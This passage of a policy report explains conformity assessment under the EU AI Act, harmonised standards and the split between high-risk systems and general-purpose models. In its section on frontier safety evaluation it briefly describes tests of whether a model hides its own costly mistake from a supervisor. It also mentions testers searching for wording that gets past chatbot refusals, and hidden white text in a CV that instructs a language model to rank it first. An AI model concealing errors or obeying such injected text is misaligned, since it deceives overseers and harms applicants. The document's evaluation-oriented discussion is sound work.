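# Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act and its effect on frontier safety evaluation

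## The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages up to August 2028. Most of it regulates AI systems the way older European laws regulate toys or medical devices. Before selling an AI system for a sensitive use, such as sorting job applications, a company must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. This procedure is called conformity assessment.

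General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large models that underlie chatbots and many other products, do not go through conformity assessment. Articles 51 to 56 set separate duties for the companies that develop them. Under Articles 88 to 94, the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises those companies through its AI Office. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them for risks to society at large, but this evaluation does not result in a certificate or a CE mark.

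The Act's definitions separate high-risk systems from general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's list of defined terms, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the requirements for such systems, so the term does not apply to models.

The rules are separate partly for historical reasons. The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* recounts that the first draft of the law did not include GPAI models, which the drafters added as generative AI spread rapidly. By then they already had a structure for systems, and they gave models their own chapter. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes that chapter as a deliberately different regulatory approach from the rest of the Act.

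### How EU product law works

European legislators once wrote detailed technical specifications into law, product by product. The European Communities' *Guide to the implementation of directives based on the New Approach* (2000) describes the principle of the later reform, which was to "limit public intervention to what is essential" and leave the rest, as far as possible, to industry. The current version of this method is the New Legislative Framework. The European Commission's training slides on the framework (2024) list the parts that recur across product laws, including essential requirements, harmonised standards, conformity assessment, the CE mark and market surveillance.

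EU toy safety law, for example, sets essential requirements in general terms, such as that a toy must not choke or poison a child, and includes few measurements. European standards organisations supply the detail, such as how hard to pull on a teddy bear's eye to test whether it comes off. Using their standards is voluntary. But once the Commission has requested a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard and carries a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume that a toy made to the standard meets the requirements it covers.

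The manufacturer then tests the toy, keeps the results in a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the letters CE on the product, after which it can sell the toy in every member state. For riskier products, or where no suitable standard exists, the law may also require an examination by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state. Once the toy is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can take it from a shop shelf, ask for the file and order the product off the market.

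The CE mark is the manufacturer's own claim. No authority issues it, and many goods that carry it go on sale before any official has checked them. According to *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a notice from the English chartered accountants' institute (ICAEW) about the Commission's handbook on these rules, the same approach applies to machinery, medical equipment, radio equipment and drones. The handbook is not binding law, but it is key to interpreting the rules.

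The AI Act applies this method to high-risk systems. Its essential requirements include risk management, data governance, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, the European Commission's text of *Article 43* prescribes internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system without a notified body.

The rules for high-risk systems assume that a system has a specified purpose. Article 3 defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and "performance" as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. Someone assessing a tool for sorting CVs therefore knows roughly what to test: whether it ranks candidates accurately, and whether it puts women or older applicants at a disadvantage. A GPAI model has no such fixed use. It counts as general-purpose because it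 can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and no provider would list the tasks that worry regulators most, such as help with a cyberattack, as intended uses. A test of fitness for purpose would miss these tasks, so for the most capable models the Act starts from what the model can do.

### One company with a model and a chatbot

A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not customers pay. If a company trains a large language model, rents access to it to other businesses, and offers the public a free chatbot that runs on it, the company is the provider of both the model and the chatbot.

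A chatbot is a system because it adds an interface through which people can use the model, its trained component. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* base this distinction on one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), which states that models are essential components of systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

The company could not avoid the duties for models by selling only the chatbot and keeping the model to itself. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and makes that system available. Models used purely for internal processes are exempt only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.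 Models with systemic risk never qualify for this exemption.

The company's duties for its chatbot depend on how the chatbot is used. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, and the company's main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Most AI systems carry even fewer duties. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of them would face no requirements.

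A system becomes high-risk in one of two ways. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight sensitive areas, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples including exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring. Annex I lists existing product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is either a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires third-party assessment. The Commission's example is software for robot-assisted surgery.

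Suppose a recruitment firm rents the company's model and builds a CV-sorting tool on it. The recruitment firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must carry out the conformity assessment. The model's developer does not have to assess the tool, but it must agree in writing to give the firm the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. If the developer sells a CV-sorting tool of its own, it must put the tool through conformity assessment and also meet its separate duties for the underlying model.

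Supervision normally follows the same division, with national authorities overseeing systems and the AI Office overseeing models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law commonly known as the AI Omnibus, makes a large exception. It gives the AI Office exclusive competence over most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying model. The developer's own CV tool would therefore come under the AI Office, and the recruitment firm's under a national authority, even if the two tools did the same job. Several categories fall outside this exception, including AI in regulated products, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice.

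The last distinction, between GPAI models with and without systemic risk, concerns only the model. A GPAI model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard changes as the technology advances. To make this standard workable, the Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The Commission can change that threshold and can designate other models, considering factors such as their autonomy and use of tools.

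A systemic risk is specific to these capabilities and can spread at scale through products built on the model. It has a significant effect on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its possible harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports the Commission's list of risks that providers must address: loss of control over AI, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, dangers to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

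The line between model and system is less clear than the example may suggest. Article 3 defines 70 terms but not "AI model", even though it defines a GPAI model as "an AI model" with certain further properties. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds the same gap in other governance frameworks and argues that it causes practical difficulty wherever a law gives model providers and system providers different duties. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot may be separate software that belongs to the chatbot rather than the model, yet the model's safety in use can depend on it.

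The European Commission treats a typical AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence, as a system that contains a general-purpose AI model, so the rules for high-risk systems and the rules for general-purpose models can both apply.

### The timetable and the reasons for the delay

The two sets of rules apply from different dates. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply. It did not change the main dates for GPAI models.

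| Rules | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of GPAI model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

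The European Parliament and Council explain in the Omnibus's recitals why they postponed the rules. The technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late, as were the common specifications and guidance that could have been used instead. Member states had also been slow to set up their national authorities and the conformity assessment framework. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs by more than was justified. None of these reasons is that the requirements themselves were wrong.

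The Commission had proposed a more flexible arrangement, in which the high-risk rules would have applied after a transition period that began when it confirmed that standards and other support were available. The rules would have applied no later than 16 months after the original date for Annex III uses and 12 months after it for Annex I products. Parliament and Council dropped the confirmation requirement and turned these outer limits into fixed dates for legal certainty. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the rules will apply on those dates even if the standards are late again.

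The Act also has a grace period. A provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a type of high-risk system on the market before the new date in December 2027 can keep selling that type without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The grace period gives other providers a reason to launch before December 2027, but AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long.

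Although the AI Act is built on product safety, no provider has to complete a conformity assessment under it until December 2027. The rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the first draft, already apply. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, require corrections and impose fines.

### Frontier safety evaluation

The most important tests of general-purpose models are known outside the law as frontier safety evaluations. They check the most capable models for dangerous capabilities and harmful tendencies, and test the strength of their safeguards. The Act's term is "model evaluation".

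A capability test measures what a model can do when evaluators try hard to make it succeed. They might give it hacking tools and a simulated company network, and record whether it can break in and copy a protected file. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do without such pressure. Evaluators might let it manage a simulated account on which it has made a costly mistake, and count how often it hides the mistake from its supervisor. A safeguard test assumes a danger exists and tests the defences against it. Specialists might spend several days looking for wording that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a toxin, which it normally refuses to do.

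A good result on one of these tests does not replace the others. A model that never hides its mistakes may still be able to break into the network, and a chatbot that refuses every direct request may comply with a disguised one. The tests also differ from the assessment of a CV-sorting tool, whose provider has fixed its use in advance and can measure how well it works for that purpose.

Some developers ran tests of this kind before any law required them to, which makes the Act's contribution harder to isolate. Three questions are relevant to it: what each set of rules requires a provider to do, and who checks the work; which tests would satisfy the AI Office; and whether the Act leads to more frontier safety evaluation, or more standardised evaluation, than developers would have carried out without it.

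## How a provider assesses its own high-risk system

Article 43 prescribes internal control for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education and employment. A provider in these areas may hire an auditor, but the audit does not replace the provider's own assessment. In the eighth area, biometrics, providers may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. AI systems in Annex I products follow the procedure in the relevant product law.

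The recruitment firm that builds its CV-sorting tool on a rented language model will therefore assess the tool itself. The firm also decides whether the tool is high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) describes an exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption must record its reasons, register the system and show the reasons to a national authority on request. Software that converts CVs to a single format might qualify. A tool that ranks candidates would not, because it profiles people, and the Act always treats Annex III systems that do so as high-risk.

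### The steps in Annex VI

The whole procedure takes up four short points in *Annex VI*, and the first of these merely introduces the other three.

The provider begins with its quality management system, the written policies and procedures by which it develops and maintains its products. Article 17 lists what these must cover, from data management to the reporting of serious incidents. For testing, the key requirement is that the provider set out examination, test and validation procedures for use before, during and after development, and state how often to run them. The recruitment firm must therefore show that it has a testing plan before it considers any result. A small firm can run its quality management system on a smaller scale. Microenterprises could already use a simplified version of some elements, and the European Parliament and Council extended this option to most small and medium-sized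 companies.

The provider then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare this documentation before the system goes on sale, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. The contents include the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, and the test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

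Finally, the provider verifies that the design and development process, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation. If the recruitment firm has written that it will compare results for men and women every three months, it must have set up a way to do so. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply. The template was originally meant to be binding, but the legislators made it voluntary so that providers could fit their monitoring to their own organisations.

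None of these steps requires a new test. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a German technical association that sells AI consulting, describes internal control as internal checks and document reviews. The provider must run the tests earlier, during development, and the assessment can be no better than the test reports in the file.

Once satisfied, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the system's compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It affixes the CE mark, which can be digital for software, and registers the system in an EU database before selling it. For a recruitment tool, the entry is public and includes the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy. The provider can then start selling the system, and no outsider is required to look at a test report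 first.

### What the provider has to test

Article 9 places a general duty on the provider to test its system, as part of a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, and estimates how these risks change under foreseeable misuse. It takes measures against them until it judges the remaining risk "to be acceptable". Tests help the provider choose these measures, and must also ensure that the system works consistently for its purpose and meets the Act's other requirements.

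*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended Act, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". A metric is a quantity the provider measures, such as the share of qualified applicants that a hiring tool passes on to a recruiter, and a threshold is the value the metric has to reach. The Act does not define "probabilistic", but the word suits systems that learn from data. These systems always make some errors, so a tester can require a certain success rate but not success every time.

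Article 9 requires the threshold to be "prior defined", so a firm may not measure 87% and then announce that its target was 85%. But the article does not require the firm to lodge its threshold with anyone before the test, so the dates in the firm's own file may be the only proof that the threshold came first. The rules are stricter for trials under real-world conditions. Outside regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, a market surveillance authority must approve the provider's plan before the trial starts, although the provider may treat 30 days without a reply as approval.

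Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data. As the law firm CMS summarises them, the data must be relevant to the system's purpose, sufficiently representative of the people it will affect and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. A provider that tested its tool only on the CVs of recent graduates would learn little about how it treats a 55-year-old.

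Some of these checks need data that companies are normally not allowed to use. To test whether the tool disadvantages applicants of a certain ethnic origin, the firm has to know the origin of the applicants in its test, and EU data protection law generally prohibits processing such information. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The European Parliament and Council moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other systems and models. A provider may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be sufficient, must keep other parties from accessing it, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. These conditions protect the applicants, but they may also prevent an outside auditor from repeating the test on the same data.

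Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A robust CV tool can handle a badly scanned page or an unusual layout, and a secure one resists hidden white text instructing the language model to rank a CV first. If the tool keeps learning after sale, the provider must also address feedback loops, which could arise if the firm retrained the tool on hiring decisions the tool had influenced. The provider needs to test for all of this, but the European Commission's *Article 15* requires only an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity".

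The three articles give no figure, only words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". The European Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the level depends on the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, but sets no deadline. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, separates yes-or-no checks from those that need judgement, and puts the suitability of accuracy thresholds in the second group.

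A single maximum error rate for every use in Annex III would be arbitrary, since a rate that an employer could tolerate in an initial screening of CVs might be unacceptable in software that decides who gets emergency care. The provider sets its own threshold where harmonised standards leave it open. Those standards may narrow the choice, because a provider that follows them benefits from a presumption of conformity.

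### An invented example: testing a CV-screening tool

Suppose the recruitment firm decides before testing that its tool must forward at least 90% of qualified applicants. The firm, its tool and all the figures here are invented. A tool can by chance do better on a sample than it would overall, so the firm will judge the result by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated from the sample by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

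For an observed rate p among n qualified applicants, a common approximation of the lower end is p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The firm could run a large test or a small one:

| Qualified applicants in the test | Passed on by the tool | Observed rate | Lower end of the interval | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 920 | 92% | about 90.3% | Met |
| 200 | 184 | 92% | about 88.2% | Not met |

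The tool performs equally well in both tests, but it fails the smaller one because 200 applicants are too few to rule out a true rate below 90%. At an observed rate of 92%, the firm would need just over 700 applicants.

The Act does not require the firm to use a confidence interval. If the firm had compared the observed rate directly with its threshold, the tool would have passed both times. How the firm interprets the result therefore matters as much as the threshold, and a file that reports "92% against a target of 90%" means little without the sample size.

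A worse flaw in the metric is that a tool that forwarded every applicant, qualified or not, would score 100% despite being useless. The firm needs a second measure, such as the share of unqualified applicants the tool rejects, and has to decide how to balance the two.

An average can also hide poor results for one group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants are over 55 and the tool passes on 82 of them. If it passes on 838 of the other 900, the total is still 920 and the tool meets its threshold. Among older applicants, though, the confidence interval runs from about 74.5% to 89.5%, entirely below 90%. The firm would discover this only if it broke down the results by age. Article 10's duty to look for bias gives it a reason to do so, but the firm again chooses which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept.

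A firm can also raise its chance of passing by repeating the test. If the tool's true rate were exactly 90%, it would have about a 3% chance of passing a single test of 1,000 applicants. If the firm ran ten such tests on fresh samples and kept only the best result, the chance would rise to about one in four. Annex IV calls for all test reports, so the file should include the failed tests, but an authority that later reads the file can detect selective reporting only if the firm has included them.

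Someone also has to decide which applicants were qualified. If the firm uses its recruiters' past decisions, the test measures how closely the tool matches those decisions, including any prejudice in them.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Article 43 requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", even if the system remains with the same customer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose.

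Changing the colours in the CV tool's interface clearly does not affect compliance. But if the firm starts selling the tool for promotion decisions, the tool's purpose has changed and it needs a new assessment.

A change of the underlying model is harder to handle. If the developer replaces the version that the recruitment firm rents with a newer one, and the firm had not planned for this, it needs a new assessment only if the new model affects compliance. The firm can find that out only by running its tests again. If the tool then advances 915 of 1,000 qualified applicants instead of 920, the lower end of the interval falls to about 89.8%, just below the threshold. But a difference of five applicants between samples could easily arise by chance, so the tool would have failed the test without good evidence that it had become worse.

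If a system continues to learn after sale, changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification under the Act when the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The firm could plan to retrain its tool every month and specify the data it would use and how much the results may change. But the provider also writes this plan, and the more changes the plan allows, the fewer will lead to a new assessment.

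Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a hypothetical dispute. A hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease breaks out, mostly among older people, and the patients no longer resemble those in the system's training data. For about a month, the provider retrains the system overnight on new hospital data. It also adds constraints meant to make the system treat age groups more fairly and changes how the system explains its results. The hospital's engineers make further modifications that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. Many of the doctors disagree and want a full reassessment.

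Ferrario would settle such cases by comparing the system's function, the list of qualities that make it trustworthy and the degree to which it has them. By this test, the hospital's system is no longer the same unless the provider had planned the changes, because the fairness constraints and new explanations altered the list. Stable accuracy does not show that a system has stayed the same, since the Act has several requirements and a system can get worse on one while holding steady on another. But the test is conceptual, and Ferrario has not validated it as a compliance procedure. It also depends on the provider having already described the system precisely, and he recommends that providers state the intended purpose in terms that others can test.

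Under Article 25, a customer, such as a hospital, that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and must assess it. The original provider must then cooperate. Since the Omnibus, this includes telling the new provider about known limitations and failures.

AI agents are harder still, because their behaviour can change without anyone editing the software. An agent that screens applicants may store memories of earlier cases, respond to feedback and use outside tools that themselves change. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider cannot trace how its behaviour drifts. This seems right, because a provider that does not know how its system has changed can hardly show that the documentation still describes it. But no court or authority has ruled on this, and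 as of early 2026 Nannini and colleagues found no AI Office guidance on changes in behaviour during use. Article 96 does require the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification in general.

### The dispute over self-assessment

The obvious objection to internal control is that the provider chooses the metric, the threshold and the data, decides whether its own system passes, and profits if it does. As the CV example shows, the provider can get the result it wants without falsifying anything, by setting a less ambitious goal or choosing a convenient average.

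Outside assessment does not fully solve the problem either. Jacobs and three colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, which oversees such organisations.

Supporters of internal control can reply that the provider's assessment is not final. Once the system is on sale, a market surveillance authority can demand the technical documentation, the data behind the tests and, in some circumstances, the source code. For systems the AI Office supervises, such as a CV tool sold by the developer of the underlying model, the European Parliament and Council have empowered it to enter business premises, copy records and order access to the system. It can also recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules. Rejected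 applicants can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of the decision.

*Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online edition of the amended law, lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. In each case, the higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small and mid-sized ones. A recruitment firm with a turnover of €10 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €300,000 for an inadequate assessment.

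Liability is a weaker deterrent here than it may seem. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale from December 2026, covers software and does not require the victim to prove fault. But it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data. It might help a patient wrongly given low priority by a triage system. A qualified job applicant who never got an interview has suffered none of these harms and would have to rely on other law, such as anti-discrimination rules.

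All these remedies come after the sale and depend on someone noticing a problem. An applicant can see their own rejection but not the hundreds of other decisions that would reveal a pattern. The authorities could look for such a pattern, but until the rules apply there is no record of how often they check or what they find.

The threat of inspection should work best against a provider that skipped its tests or lied about them, because the missing or false reports would be evidence against it. It is less useful against a provider that tested honestly but chose an easy target. To penalise the recruitment firm for choosing 90%, an authority would have to show that 90% was not "appropriate" for a CV tool, and the Act sets no minimum figure.

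Article 43 allows the Commission to move any of the seven other areas in Annex III to assessment by a notified body, in whole or in part, without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

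## How technical standards turn legal requirements into tests

The recruitment firm in the example had to decide for itself what level of accuracy was "appropriate" for a CV tool. In EU product law, harmonised standards usually settle such details. By December 2026 the Commission had cited only one such standard for the AI Act. It covers how a provider organises its work, which has little direct bearing on how well a system must perform.

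### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

In May 2023, before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for AI. Both are private European organisations whose members are national standards bodies. CENELEC handles electrical technology and CEN most other fields. In 2025, the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act.

Experts draft the standards in working groups of JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. European Commission officials attend as non-voting observers. They explain the law to the experts and look for problems that could later block a standard. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that there were seven observers, five of them from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. In February 2025,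 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts that existed at the time.

CEN and CENELEC submit each draft standard to their national members for a public enquiry, in which the members collect comments in their own countries and vote. Normally the committee then revises the draft and the members hold a second, formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that AI standards can skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive, in which case JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version. The two organisations called this an exceptional and temporary measure.

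According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of a published standard before citing it in the Official Journal. Its staff check whether the standard gives the protection the Act requires and whether it fulfils the request. They can draw on the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, which described what it expected of the standards in an October 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*.

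EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the whole procedure. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, nearly three and a half years after the first request. According to a timeline from the Council of the European Union, the original deadline for adopting the standards was April 2025, and the second request moved it to August 2026.

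### What the presumption of conformity covers

Because of the presumption of conformity, an authority that disagrees with a provider's approach has to show why. If a standard prescribed how to test CV tools, the recruitment firm could cite the relevant clause instead of defending its own method. A firm may still legally use its own method, but it then has to justify that method in full.

Under Article 40, following a cited standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission overstated this in its reply to the Ombudsman when it wrote that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a digest by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reports that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. The recruitment firm could follow every clause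 of EN 18286 and still sell a tool that overlooks older applicants, and the presumption would be no defence under Articles 10 or 15.

It is not certain that EN 18286 gives providers a presumption of conformity even with Article 17, which covers quality management. In its second request, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering only Articles 9 to 15. But the Commission asked for a standard on Article 17 in the same request, and the European Parliament and Council have since referred to a presumption for the part of the Act that contains Article 17. Providers therefore have good reason to rely on EN 18286, though only a court could settle the question.

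Authorities can also challenge a provider that claims the presumption of conformity, either by checking whether it followed the standard or by showing that the system fails the legal requirement anyway. Article 79 names shortcomings in a harmonised standard as one possible cause of non-compliance. If the standard is inadequate, the European Parliament or a member state can file a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

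In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private organisations write them, so the Court can rule on what they mean. The Commission responded by checking drafts more closely, partly to avoid legal challenges.

For some companies, standards also determine who carries out the assessment. Product laws listed in Annex I sometimes let a manufacturer avoid using a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EN 18286 is not enough, because it covers quality management, which is a duty of the provider rather than a requirement for the system.

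### The main drafts in December 2026

Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site on standards and quality, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published ones include reports on data governance and environmental sustainability, and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. Few of the published documents are therefore tools for showing compliance. The prefix "prEN" in the table marks a draft European standard.

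| Subject | Number | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | A provider's policies and procedures | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Managing the risks of AI systems | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; not cited |
| Trustworthiness, part 1 | prEN 18229-1 | Logging, the automatic recording of a system's operation | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; not cited |
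| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Criteria for judging protection against vulnerabilities | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; not cited |

JTC 21 is also drafting standards on data quality and bias, and a second part of the trustworthiness standard, on accuracy and robustness. These drafts matter most to the recruitment firm because they correspond to the requirements behind its choice of test data and its 90% threshold. The Commission had not cited any of them by December 2026 either.

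The published schedules leave little time for further delay. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives August 2025 as the due date for sending the cybersecurity draft to enquiry, but the draft went more than eight months later. The logging draft went to enquiry over fifteen months late, according to the entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, which now lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date. If the Commission then took three months to cite the standard, as it did with EN 18286, providers would have about three months left before the high-risk rules apply. They can start work from the drafts, but a draft may still change and gives them no presumption of conformity.

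### How specific the standards are

*EN 18286* prescribes a process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. A standard that broad can require a firm to have a procedure for choosing metrics, but can hardly specify which error rate to accept. *EN 18286* changes how the recruitment firm organises and documents its tests but not the 90% threshold, although CEN-CENELEC claims that it "changes everything". Narrower standards, such as one for recruitment software and another for credit scoring, could set such thresholds, but JTC 21 would have to write many more standards and is already late with the general ones.

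*prEN 18282* goes further, with a stated scope of providing objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves an objective related to a vulnerability. For hidden white text in a CV, the firm's objective is to stop the text from affecting the ranking, and its measure might be a filter that removes the text. An assessor could use such criteria to conclude that the filter was inadequate, even if the firm had followed all its own procedures.

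A standard can set criteria for adequacy without specifying a test method or a numerical threshold. A method would specify which attacks to try and how often, and a threshold would set how many may succeed. The scope of *prEN 18282* does not commit the standard to either, so two competent testers could apply it to the same filter and disagree.

Providers may not need this standard. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the declaration of conformity covers them. The AI Act contains the same rule.

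### Common specifications and joint standards

If suitable standards are not available, the Commission can write the technical rules itself under Article 41. These rules, called common specifications, give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. The Commission may adopt them if CEN and CENELEC refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not match the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. Even then, it may do so only if no suitable standard has been cited and none is likely to be cited within a reasonable period.

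Common specifications are less voluntary than standards, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them, in whole or in part, once it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements.

The August 2026 deadline has passed for most of the drafts, so one of the conditions seems to be met. The other is harder to meet, because several drafts have already entered enquiry and the Commission would struggle to argue that no standard was coming. The option should become more useful during 2027 if the planned publication dates slip again, but by then the Commission would have little time to write anything itself. It would also need technical experts, many of whom presumably already work on the JTC 21 drafts.

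Some companies must comply with both the AI Act and an older product law. The maker of software for robot-assisted surgery, for instance, must also meet the rules for medical devices, and could end up testing the same function twice and writing two reports. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council therefore ordered the Commission to request joint standards from the standards organisations "without undue delay", so that companies could show compliance with both laws together.

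The joint deliverables are to build on the harmonised standards already cited under each law, and the only one cited for AI is EN 18286. JTC 21 or its counterparts could start with quality management, but joint rules for testing accuracy will have to wait for the underlying AI standard. The Omnibus also calls for "standardisation deliverables", a term that includes reports and guidance, and for harmonised standards only where appropriate. A joint report might save a manufacturer some work but would not give it a presumption of conformity. Because the rules for AI in regulated products start later, there is more time for this work than for standards on CV-screening tools.

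The Omnibus moved most of the AI requirements for machinery into the machinery law. Until machinery-specific AI standards exist, manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

### The prospect of standards for general-purpose models

Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for all the duties of GPAI model providers, including the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk. A developer that followed such a standard would be presumed to comply with the duties it covered. The Code of Practice gives no such presumption, as the European Parliament and Council point out in the Omnibus's recitals.

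The Commission has not used this possibility in either of its two requests to CEN and CENELEC. The title of the second request limits it to high-risk AI systems, and the joint standards ordered in the Omnibus also concern high-risk systems. JTC 21's experts could work on the subject without a request, but only a standard that the Commission has requested can become a harmonised standard.

The time it takes to write a standard would be a serious problem. If the Commission requested a standard for GPAI evaluation in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the standard would not be cited until mid-2030. By then, a fixed set of test questions would probably be too easy for the newest models, and developers could have trained on it. Rules for running and reporting evaluations should stay useful for longer, so a standard is more likely to cover those.

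The Commission also has less reason to hurry with standards for GPAI models, because their developers already have the Code, whereas high-risk systems have no detailed rules without standards. A formal standard would give GPAI developers more legal certainty, but it would be slower to change than the Code.

### Criticism of the standards process

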